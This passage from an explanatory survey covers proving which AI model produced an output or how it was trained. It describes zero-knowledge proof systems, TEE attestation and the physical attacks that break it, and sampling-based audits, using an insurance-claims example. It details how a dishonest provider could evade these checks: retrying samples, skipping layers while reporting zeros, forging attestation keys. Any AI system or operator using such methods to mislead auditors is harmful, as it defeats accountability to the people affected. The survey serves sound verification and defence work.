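This number is not comparable to Sable's, though it looks far better. Wang assumes the figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ at the start, and the total does not account for how much computing the cheater did, whereas Sable's bound grows with every hash. As Wang notes, NanoZK would also not withstand a quantum computer, because it relies on the discrete logarithm problem. Sable's cryptography uses only hash functions.

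Proving layers separately keeps the proofs small, at about 83 KB for 12 layers, and lets many machines work at once. But the measurements cover only small models. The largest complete layer Wang proved handles 128 numbers per token and took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, Wang projects a proving time of about 14 minutes with a GPU. An auditor could save time by verifying only the most influential layers, but a provider that knew which layers would be checked could cheat in the others. Wang therefore offers this option as a way to make better use of a limited audit budget and makes no security claim for it.

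### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that the AI company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It is a different system from the FlashProve-Next that Song describes. The team tested FlashProve on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of those parameters. The prover therefore has much less to prove than the model's full size suggests.

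FlashProve, like Sable, uses lookup tables, Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees. Unlike Sable's proofs, its proofs are zero-knowledge, so a company can use it without revealing its weights. It includes machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds. The provider takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

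Those overheads are large, but proving has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second, so it needs about nine seconds for the same number.

The speed counts every token in the request, most of which the user supplied. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, and that the overhead compares proving with prompt processing. Checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed. Ordinary services spend more GPU time on a generated token than on a prompt token, so the overhead might be lower for requests with long replies.

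The limit of 16 million requests also depends on how many requests the provider puts in each batch. According to Solberg, the commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, and the tests used batches of 24 requests. An insurer that makes 400 decisions a day could use one commitment for more than a century if it put 24 decisions in every batch, but for less than five years if it proved each decision separately.

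These numbers don't reflect several limits that make FlashProve harder to use for real claims. The request and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 English words), and the model has to be a mixture of experts. Infobae adds that the architecture stays visible and that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling and that a reply cut short can pass as a complete one. If the model wrote "Refuse the carpet. Pay for the kitchen.", the insurer could send only the first sentence with a valid proof. This cheat would fail with Sable, because its proofs include the rule for when a reply ends.

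### What a proof costs

The table compares FlashProve with Sable's results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 44 tokens a second for a single 4,096-token sequence; 65 for four together | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 |
| Overhead | 41 to 50 times the same integer model's running time | 72 to 94 times prompt processing in vLLM |
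| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking time, one core or thread | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 21 seconds |
| Secrecy of weights | None | Yes |
| Part of the reply checked | All of it, including sampling and stopping | One token by default; all of it under a looser test |

The overheads use different baselines. Sable's overhead for a 4,096-token sequence is 50 compared with Solberg's own serving program, and about 90 compared with a fast 8-bit one. The second figure is close to FlashProve's overhead. Solberg also compares the systems by proving time per token and per parameter in use. On that measure, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable on ordinary models and 6 to 11 times faster on a mixture of experts, although the two systems ran on different chips.

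Whether these costs are acceptable depends on what the answer is worth. At rented GPU prices, Solberg puts a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. An insurer that proved 400 decisions a day at the lower price would pay about $26 a day, which is trivial compared with a £4,000 claim. The insurer would need FlashProve because its model is private, and FlashProve could prove 400 full-length requests in about an hour on one chip. For casual chat, a proof that costs dozens of times as much as the answer makes little sense.

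Proof size is a separate problem. Sable's current proof is 135 MiB, which few claimants will want to receive with a refusal letter, and Solberg describes it as a proof for auditors. The planned remedy is recursion, in which a second, much shorter proof shows that a verifier would accept the first. Solberg has built the part that proves hash computations and estimates that it would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens. The verifier's arithmetic and the zero-knowledge layers are still missing.

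### Proofs about training

A proof of inference doesn't show where the weights came from, which an auditor may also want to know. Training is much harder to prove. FlashProve does not cover it, but at FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, one chip would need about 290 years to prove a single pass over a trillion training tokens, and 1,000 chips would need about 15 weeks. This estimate includes the model's predictions but not the calculations that update the weights. Each update also produces new weights to commit to. At 39 minutes per commitment, 100,000 updates would take one machine more than seven years.

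A trainer can more easily prove something about the finished model, such as its score on an auditor's data. With zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, the insurer could commit to its model, receive 1,000 past claims from the auditor, and prove that the model decided 940 of them correctly. The auditor could not tell from the score whether the training data contained postcodes, since a model that learned from postcodes might score just as well.

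Other researchers want to prove facts about the training run. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of how much computation a run used. A regulator could use such a proof to enforce a limit on training computation without seeing the data or the weights.

### The integer version is not the model people usually get

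Sable and FlashProve both prove statements about an integer version of a model, while most services run a floating-point version. If the insurer decides claims with the floating-point model but proves the integer model's computation, the proof may support a different decision from the one the insurer made.

On Wikipedia text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different most probable token from the original at 13.7% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

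Small differences per token add up over a whole reply. If disagreements occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match at every position with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. The FlashProve team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's top choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position. An honest provider that served the floating-point model would therefore fail a strict check almost every time, so failing it would not be evidence of cheating.

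One response is to relax the check, as FlashProve does with an optional test that lets a reply depart from the integer model's top choices. This helps honest providers, but it may also give a dishonest one some choice over the reply. A claimant most needs the proof when the decision is close, but if the model rates "approve" only slightly above "refuse", a tolerant test might accept either word, and the insurer could pick the cheaper one. The approximate version of sumcheck that Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues developed would have the same problem, because proving that two nearly equal scores are roughly right does not establish which is higher.

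Solberg proposes serving the integer model itself instead of the floating-point original. The auditor would test and certify the integer version, and the insurer would use it for every claim. Solberg has built a program that runs the integer model. It processes a 4,096-token sequence, including 16 generated tokens, in 1.86 seconds, compared with about 1.06 seconds for a fast 8-bit program.

Using integers reduces accuracy somewhat. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher in the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B than in the original. Solberg traces about a third of this increase to using 8-bit numbers in attention, the part of the model that weights earlier tokens by relevance. Two newer Qwen3 models lose less on practical tests. Their integer versions score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 on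 GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers ran no such tests.

Losses of this size seem tolerable for many uses, and providers already round weights to 8 or 4 bits to save money. But an average score can hide changes that affect one group of claimants more than another. An auditor who tested the floating-point model for fairness would have to repeat the tests on the integer version, because the first certificate does not apply to it.

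The insurer could also reduce the problem by proving only the decision. The integer model would read the claim file and output one token, "approve" or "refuse", and a floating-point model would write the letter explaining the decision. FlashProve's default mode proves exactly one token, so it suits this arrangement if the file fits into 1,024 tokens. The claimant's proof would not cover the reasons given in the letter.

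## The view that trusted hardware should vouch for the computation

To prove its decisions mathematically, an insurer has to run an integer version of its model and use dozens of times the usual computing time. People who favour trusted hardware avoid both requirements by having the processor certify which program it runs. The insurer keeps its ordinary floating-point model and runs it at close to its ordinary speed, because the processor's extra work is mainly encrypting data that leaves the chip and signing a short report for each connection. The machine also hashes the weights, but only when it loads them.

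Companies already use this approach with large models. Google's *Private AI Compute* announces a service that runs the company's most capable Gemini models inside an attested boundary. The same hardware can also attest to a training program. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, in May 2025 Google announced cloud machines with Nvidia H100 chips for confidential training and inference.

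### How remote attestation works

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's own operating system should be unable to read or change it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure for a service that summarises messages and suggests replies. If the insurer used the same design, with an AMD processor, a claimant's phone would check it as follows:

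1. When the insurer's virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the chip hashes its firmware and the core of its operating system. This hash is the measurement. The measured software then checks the hash of everything it loads next, including the claims program and the model. It also checks a signed report from the GPU.
2. Each chip holds a unique secret. The security processor combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware to make a signing key, so a chip running older firmware has a different key.
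3. The phone sends a nonce, and the software in the TEE creates a fresh pair of keys. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware versions and hashes that cover the fresh public key and the nonce.
4. The phone checks the signature through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key, which the phone already has, certifies an intermediate key, and the intermediate key certifies the chip's key.
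5. The phone compares the measurements with entries in a public log. For Private Processing, the internet company Cloudflare keeps this log.
6. If everything matches, the phone sends the claim file over a connection that only the holder of the fresh private key could have set up.

These steps convince the claimant but not a court. Both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection hold the same keys, so the claimant could have invented the insurer's reply, as with the one-time authentication tag. The reports that WhatsApp users can export have this weakness, because the fields Meta lists include the response, the attestation report and the certificates, but no signature by the TEE over the response. To convince a court, the insurer's program would have to sign each letter, together with a hash of the claim file, using a key that the attestation report covers.

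### The claim in five parts

A complete security claim for the insurer's system might read:

1. System and parties: the insurer runs the certified model in a TEE. The claimant receives the letter with the program's signature, the chip's report, the certificates and the matching log entries.
2. Property: nobody can make the claimant accept a letter unless the logged program, using the logged model, produced it from the claimant's file.
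3. Adversary: the insurer's staff control the operating system, the network, the storage and the hypervisor, which is the software that manages virtual machines. They have limited computing power and never tamper with the hardware.
4. Assumptions: nobody can forge signatures or find hash collisions. The chip vendors guard their root keys and certify only genuine chips, and their firmware has no exploitable flaw. Physical security keeps tamperers away from the machine. The log is honest, and the logged program does what the auditor believes it does.
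5. Bound: the chance of breaking the cryptography is tiny, and cryptographers can calculate it. Nobody can calculate the chance that the firmware has a flaw or that a technician takes a bribe, so the claim has no overall number.

Relying on trusted hardware requires trusting the vendor, its firmware and the building's physical security, while Sable's soundness depends on none of them. The program also has to take its random seed from the claimant's nonce, as Sable does.

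### A training certificate and a messaging service

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, an early demonstration by the startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component in most servers that stores keys and measurements. The machine hashes its firmware and system files as it starts. AICert then uses the TPM to bind the training code and data to the finished weights in a certificate. An auditor who has the data can check that it matches the certificate and then search it for postcodes.

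The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet also claim more than it achieved. They say the method needs no trusted third party, but AICert relies on virtual TPMs, which are software supplied by the cloud provider, so the auditor has to trust Microsoft. They also say a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), but a certificate can identify the training data without showing that it is harmless, and they leave detecting poisoned data and models to future work.

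Meta's service instead promises that nobody else, not even Meta, can read the messages a user sends for processing. The claimant cares more about a correct decision than a secret one, but both promises depend on the same attestation. Meta's threat model includes its own insiders, its suppliers and malicious users. Outside researchers can inspect the logged programs, but the models and their standing instructions stay private, with only their hashes in the log. A model's hash would be enough for a claimant if an auditor had examined that model. Cloudflare's log is a simple list instead of a Merkle tree, so it can't supply the consistency proofs that would expose a rewritten history.

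The threat model lists several weak points. AMD excludes certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a program's effects on shared hardware. The H100's memory and the links between multiple H100s are unencrypted. When the AI searches the web, its query leaves the TEE in plain text.

Meta also acknowledged in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that physical attacks might make a compromised machine look legitimate. Its defences include encrypted memory, guarded data centres and a relay run by another company. The relay stops Meta from steering a chosen user to a chosen machine, which makes it hard to spy on one particular person. It would do little for insurance claimants, because an insurer can refuse more claims without targeting particular people.

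SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert attested connections. The client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The attestation protocol checks a server's software but not its location. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Private Processing was among the affected systems.

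### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks target Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main TEE technologies for servers. In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer memory standards.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Assumption that failed |
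|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Watching encrypted memory reveals nothing useful |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Outsiders cannot read or change protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watching encrypted memory reveals nothing useful |
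| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Memory returns the latest value written to it |

The equipment for these attacks was surprisingly cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost of that attack's equipment at under €50. The $159 cost that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* excludes research and labour, but the team has published the design.

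On Intel chips, all four attacks threaten attestation itself. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for software running outside a TEE. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own. An insurer that did this could show claimants valid evidence for the certified model while running a cheaper one on unprotected hardware.

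The results on AMD chips were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine. If that program signed refusal letters, a cheating insurer could still use the keys to sign any letter it liked and attach a genuine attestation report.

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities and advised anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for newer processors. AMD planned no fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

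Vendors sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware updates against another attack that requires physical access. But Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that firmware updates cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so those machines will remain exposed until they are retired.

Restricting physical access to hardware doesn't prevent every attack. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a 2026 attack that forged AMD attestation reports using only software. AMD treated this attack as a vulnerability and released firmware updates.

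### When the suspect owns the machine

The vendors' exclusion is reasonable for their intended customer, who rents a server in a guarded building and worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications instead use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator at all. Accountability layers do too. If the insurer runs the model on its own server, the party being held to account owns the machine and controls physical access to it. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but the insurer already has that. The parts for DDRop cost a small fraction of what the insurer would save by wrongly refusing one £4,000 claim.

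Intel's newer processors counter some of these attacks with a stronger memory mode that checks data for tampering, but how much this helps depends on who the attacker is. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the mode protects one customer's virtual machine from tampering by another, but does not stop an attacker from forging the measurement of a machine that the attacker launched. This is a large improvement for a cloud customer, but it changes little for a claimant, because the insurer would be misrepresenting its own virtual machine.

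Forged reports are also hard to detect afterwards. Someone who steals a chip's key can sign any number of them, and each passes the same checks as a genuine one. If the theft were discovered five years later, nobody could tell from the signatures alone which of the insurer's earlier letters relied on genuine reports.

Google runs the language models in its service on processors it designed, so anyone who suspects Google of cheating has to trust it as hardware vendor, operator and programmer. Outside reviews reduce the need for that trust only in the parts they cover. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, including the platform for Google's own processors, but did not review the AMD-based part.

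One remedy is for the insurer to rent its machines from a company that has no interest in its claims, but the claimant then needs evidence of where the machines are. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that standard attestation doesn't provide this. Google Cloud publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the engineer could run it on a suitable computer in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same as one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's Azure does sign a statement that a machine is in its cloud, but the chip's measurement then covers Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's operating system.

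Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, under which whoever controls a machine signs a statement saying so. The tools for it had not shipped when the engineer wrote. Another option is to accept only chips on an approved list, so that a key stolen from any other chip is useless. Meta logs the identities of its authorised machines. The insurer should not sign the statement or keep the list itself, because its claimants would again have to trust its word.

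The insurer could also run each claim on two machines with different hosts and compare the decisions. The Ritual engineer notes that this strengthens correctness, since one honest host is enough to expose a discrepancy, but weakens secrecy, since either host could leak the data. An insurer with a private model may not accept the added risk of a leak.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, finds in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still makes attacks harder and adds a significant layer of defence. This assessment fits an insurer that uses a rented data centre, because its staff would need an accomplice in the building or a flaw in the firmware to mount an attack.

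### Chips that rival states would have to trust

Renting from a neutral company is much harder when the parties are states. If two rival states agree to limit the computation in their largest training runs, each still owns its data centres and has as much physical access to the hardware as it wants. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang add in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a handful of vendors own the designs of the relevant chips, and that an international agreement cannot rest on trust in any single firm's supply chain.

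The vendor's own government might also pressure it. The Ritual engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the secret keys of the chips they sell and that a court or agency could compel them to hand the keys over. A government with those keys could forge reports without touching a machine, and its rival could not rule this out.

Purpose-built verification chips might resist physical attacks better, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing them would take six to ten years. An open design would reduce dependence on one vendor, but they expect it to take even longer, because states would have to agree on the hardware. They instead propose mathematical proofs about training, tied to network traffic that an auditor's own devices record. Nobody has built such a system, but they estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and add roughly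 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Their plan still allows attested network cards as a first step, because existing data centres could adopt them sooner than the auditor's devices.

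## The view that a measured chance of catching cheats is enough

Mathematical proofs and attested chips both cover an entire computation. People who favour sampling check a small random part of it and accept a known chance of missing a cheat. Their first argument is that checking everything costs too much. FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of the model it checks, and a company that answers millions of requests a day is unlikely to buy that many extra GPUs. Their second argument is that many cheats are profitable only when repeated many times. An insurer that swaps its certified model for a cheaper one saves almost nothing on a single claim. To save much, it has to use the cheaper model on thousands of claims, and checking a few random ones will probably expose it.

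### The sampling bound

Suppose that a fraction σ of the pieces of work is bad. A piece chosen at random is good with probability 1 − σ, so a cheater escapes k independent random checks with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. If the insurer used the cheap model for half its claims and an auditor checked 20 at random, the insurer would escape with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This probability is the same for ten thousand claims as for ten million, which is why sampling takes so little work. Rare cheating takes more checks to find. For a 95% chance of detection, the auditor needs about 300 checks if 1% of the work is bad and about 3,000 if 0.1% is.

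The formula assumes that the provider commits to all its work before anyone chooses which pieces to check, and that it cannot influence the choice. A provider that derives the choice itself, using the Fiat–Shamir transform, can change an irrelevant random value and try again until the sample avoids the bad pieces. With Q attempts, it succeeds with probability at most Q·(1 − σ)ᵏ. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt for their sampling system on the small model GPT-2. At that speed, a provider whose work is half bad would get past 20 checks in about four hours. They therefore call for a random value from outside the provider and a single registered record per request, since a provider with many registered records could pick the one with the most favorable sample.

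The bound is much weaker against a cheater who needs only one false step. Lim and Yong split a run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 chunks and commit to the values that pass between them. They then prove the first chunk, the last chunk and three chosen at random from the 161 in between. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the sample includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. An insurer could falsify one chunk's output so that the remaining chunks, computed honestly, lead to a refusal. The insurer would save no computing time but would avoid paying the £4,000 claim. Lim and Yong calculate that 160 independent audits would find the same false chunk with 95% probability, but a claimant's decision may be audited only once.

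Lim and Yong, unlike Sable, do not encode the data to spread one false value over many positions, so a single false chunk does not make any others false.

### How FlashProve-Next sets its sample sizes

Song's FlashProve-Next (November 2026) applies the bound to single responses from a private model. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model and commits to the intermediate values. It then proves, in zero knowledge, that a random sample of operations is correct to within the rounding error expected from its hardware. Operations that take more computation are more likely to be sampled.

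The samples come from three pools: the computation on the input, the computation behind the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. A single pool would make cheating on the output harder to catch. With a 10,000-token claim file and a 500-token letter, the letter accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so the insurer could write every letter with a cheaper model and still do about 95% of the work correctly.

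Song wants the chance of a successful cheat to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰ even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, and allots half of that error to sampling. The number of samples per pool, k, therefore has to satisfy

2⁶⁴ · (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹, which means (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

At σ = 0.5, each sample halves the cheater's chance of going undetected, so reaching 2⁻¹⁰⁵ takes k = 105 samples. At σ = 0.1, each sample multiplies that chance by 0.9, so reaching the same level takes 691 samples.

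| Threshold σ | Samples per pool | Samples in three pools | Proving cost relative to σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Multiplying by Q is not enough here, because more rounds of random questions follow the sampling. A provider could use one attempt on the sample and all the others on retrying a later round. Song therefore also bounds the chance of escape in each later round, keeping it at or below 2⁻¹⁰⁶.

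### What the threshold lets through

The guarantee does not cover anything below the threshold, so at the default of σ = 0.5, a provider can skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. Song says this explicitly and adds that the provider can also replace just under half of the tokens.

The test is stricter than the guarantee, because one bad operation in the sample makes the proof fail. A provider with 49% bad work in one pool would pass a given attempt with probability 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁰². But smaller cheats do get through. A provider that could make 2⁴⁰ attempts would expect to pass once with about 23% bad work in one pool.

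For the claimant, the choice of tokens matters most. If the insurer changes "approve" to "refuse" in a 300-token letter and lets the model continue from there, only one of the 300 token choices is wrong. The 105 samples miss it with probability (299/300)¹⁰⁵, or about 70%. Detection is much more likely if the model outputs only its decision, with no hidden reasoning, because the samples are then very unlikely to miss the one token that matters. Even then, the provider supplies one of the random values used to make the model's choice, and Song does not try to stop it from testing many values until one produces an unlikely refusal.

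Song replies that realistic cheats affect much more of the computation than the threshold σ. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes essentially all of the computation for that response bad. Mixing two models to stay below σ means keeping both in memory, and it saves at most a fraction σ of the cost. Two other cheats on Song's list, secretly changing the hidden instructions and replaying an old response, fail regardless of what is sampled, because the commitments and the client's nonce rule them out.

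This reply divides the argument into a provable layer, which bounds the fraction of bad work, and an empirical layer, which measures how much bad work each money-saving cheat produces. Song wants providers to publish these measurements for each model. The paper labels the kind of support each technical claim has: a definition, a written proof, a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, an assumption, a measurement, an estimate or an open question. The labels show that the figure of 105 samples has a machine-checked proof, while the claim that rounding the weights to fewer bits produces enough bad work rests on tests of particular models.

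Those tests led Song to change the design. The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using six prompts.

| Cheat | Computation saved | Bad share, counting each operation alone | Bad share, counting what fed it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute a smaller model | 21% | 82% | 100% |
| Round weights to 4 bits | Not given | 68% | 100% |
| Skip every other layer | 38% | 23% | 97% |
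| Skip every other layer and report zeros as inputs | 38% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Attend to only the last 16 tokens | 8–41% | 8% | 100% |

The fourth row exposed a loophole. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so a provider that skips a layer and reports zeros for its inputs passes nearly every check on that layer. Song now counts an operation as bad if anything up to three steps back in the computation is bad. Elsewhere the paper gives a corrected share of 38% for this cheat, which would be below the default threshold. That figure seems to count only the skipped layers.

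A more elaborate version still works in theory. A provider could avoid an estimated 70% of the work of reading a prompt, with only about 4% counted as bad, by setting the internal values of the early tokens to zero above a certain layer. Song classes this as an exotic cheat, because its only purpose is to satisfy the checks, and leaves it out of scope. Nobody has measured how it affects the answers, but an insurer might accept a model that processes little of the claim file as long as its refusals sound plausible.

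A cheater could also save computation on long files by ignoring the least important earlier tokens. In tests on the larger Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens, this could save 52–55% of the computation while staying within the rounding tolerance, or 33–37% if the system recorded one extra value per token. Song's target was 10%. These savings are upper limits, since they assume the cheater knows in advance which tokens matter least.

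### What FlashProve-Next costs so far

FlashProve-Next avoids the main drawback of the integer proofs, because the insurer can prove decisions made by the floating-point model it really uses. The tolerance seems wide enough for honest providers to pass. In tests of five models, Song's checks rejected none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows of computation. In a separate test with 12 samples, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included altered weights, 4-bit rounding and a changed hidden prompt.

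The promised reduction in proving time from sampling has not appeared yet. A full 315-sample proof for one response from Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as generating the response. A newer version, run on a different GPU with the lighter setting of 153 samples, took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the response. FlashProve's figure of 72 uses a different baseline, so it is not directly comparable. Much of the proving time goes to hiding the weights and activations inside the proof, which the verifiers of an open model would not need.

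For now, Song proposes to keep the total cost down by committing to every response but proving only 1% of them. That adds a second round of sampling. An insurer that cheats on thousands of responses will almost certainly have to prove at least one of them. If it tampers with only 20, the audit misses all of them with probability 0.99²⁰, about 82%.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Training suits sampling better than single decisions do, because a run consists of many similar updates and a trainer who wants to influence the model usually has to interfere with a lot of them. Training Witnesses, the system by Liu and Sharma (September 2026), handles each update as follows:

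1. Before the update, the system records a fingerprint of the weights, a fingerprint of the optimizer state (the running averages that the training method keeps) and hashes of the data.
2. After the update, it records new fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state.
3. It hashes these records with the verifier's nonce to get a random number, which selects about 1% of updates for checking.
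4. It replays each selected update from the saved starting point. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded results.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one in a hash chain, and discards the signing key.

The fingerprint has to be fast enough to compute at every update, so it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. If a row has three weights and the narrower matrix has a single column, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), changing any one weight changes the product. A change that keeps the product the same, such as adding 2 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second, has to alter at least two weights. With l columns, such a change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in a row, which makes the random check of one weight more likely to find it.

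Under the soundness theorem, a run with at least k invalid updates passes with probability at most ε̄ᵏ. For most cheats, ε̄ is effectively 0.99, because any replay of a bad update exposes a changed fingerprint or optimizer state. But the theorem must also cover a trainer who hides changes from the fingerprint, and its bound gives almost no assurance against that trainer. If the narrowest fingerprint has 100 columns and the model has 2.02 billion weights, a bad update might alter only 101 weights, and the chance of catching it would be 1% × 101/2.02 billion, or one in two billion.

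The evidence that the fingerprint catches such a trainer is therefore experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model using only changes in directions that the fingerprint ignores, and the fingerprint still detected every attempt they report. In other tests, they inserted, removed or replaced training text, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. Detection was nearly certain at the amounts that other researchers have found necessary to poison a model.

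The system also adds little overhead. It increased training time by at most 1.19 times and memory use by at most 1.11 times for a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. By comparison, Liu and Sharma cite an earlier zero-knowledge proof system that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

However, the theorem and the speed apply to different versions of the system. The theorem assumes a sound attestation method to show that nobody swapped the weights between updates. The fast version replaces that method with an engineering assumption about the obfuscated code on the trainer's own computer. Parts of the checker share a Python interpreter with the trainer's program. Liu and Sharma block the obvious ways of tampering there, but call the protection best-effort. Someone who broke the obfuscation could sign a false record of the whole run, which would make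 the 1% sampling rate irrelevant.

If the record is honest, an auditor with access to the training data can use it to check whether the data included a particular text, because the system stores hashes of every passage of a fixed length. The auditor could find a known customer's file this way, but could not tell whether the data contained postcodes in general, since a hash lookup needs the exact passage.

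### Following one random path through a network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the provider's work much further. Their protocol uses the fact that a neural network computes each neuron's value, or activation, from neurons in the layer before it:

1. At release, someone trusted publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
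2. For each request, the provider sends the answer and a commitment to all the activations.
3. The client picks a random output neuron. The provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, and the client recalculates the value.
4. The client picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

Anchuri and colleagues found that a simpler test, checking a few unrelated neurons, works poorly. Two similar models often differ noticeably only in their late layers, so a check in an early layer tends to pass. A path always includes the late layers and ends at an input the client already knows.

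On Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by the earlier system zkLLM. The client checked the result in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB against 183 kB. It also reveals some weights and activations, so the insurer with its private model could not use the protocol in its current form.

The security argument needs two conditions. The first is trace separation: if two models have clearly different outputs on an input, their activations also clearly differ, except with probability ε_sep. The second is that the path test accepts activations that differ this much with probability at most ε_tst. If both conditions hold, a provider that runs the wrong model and honestly commits to that model's activations escapes detection with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst.

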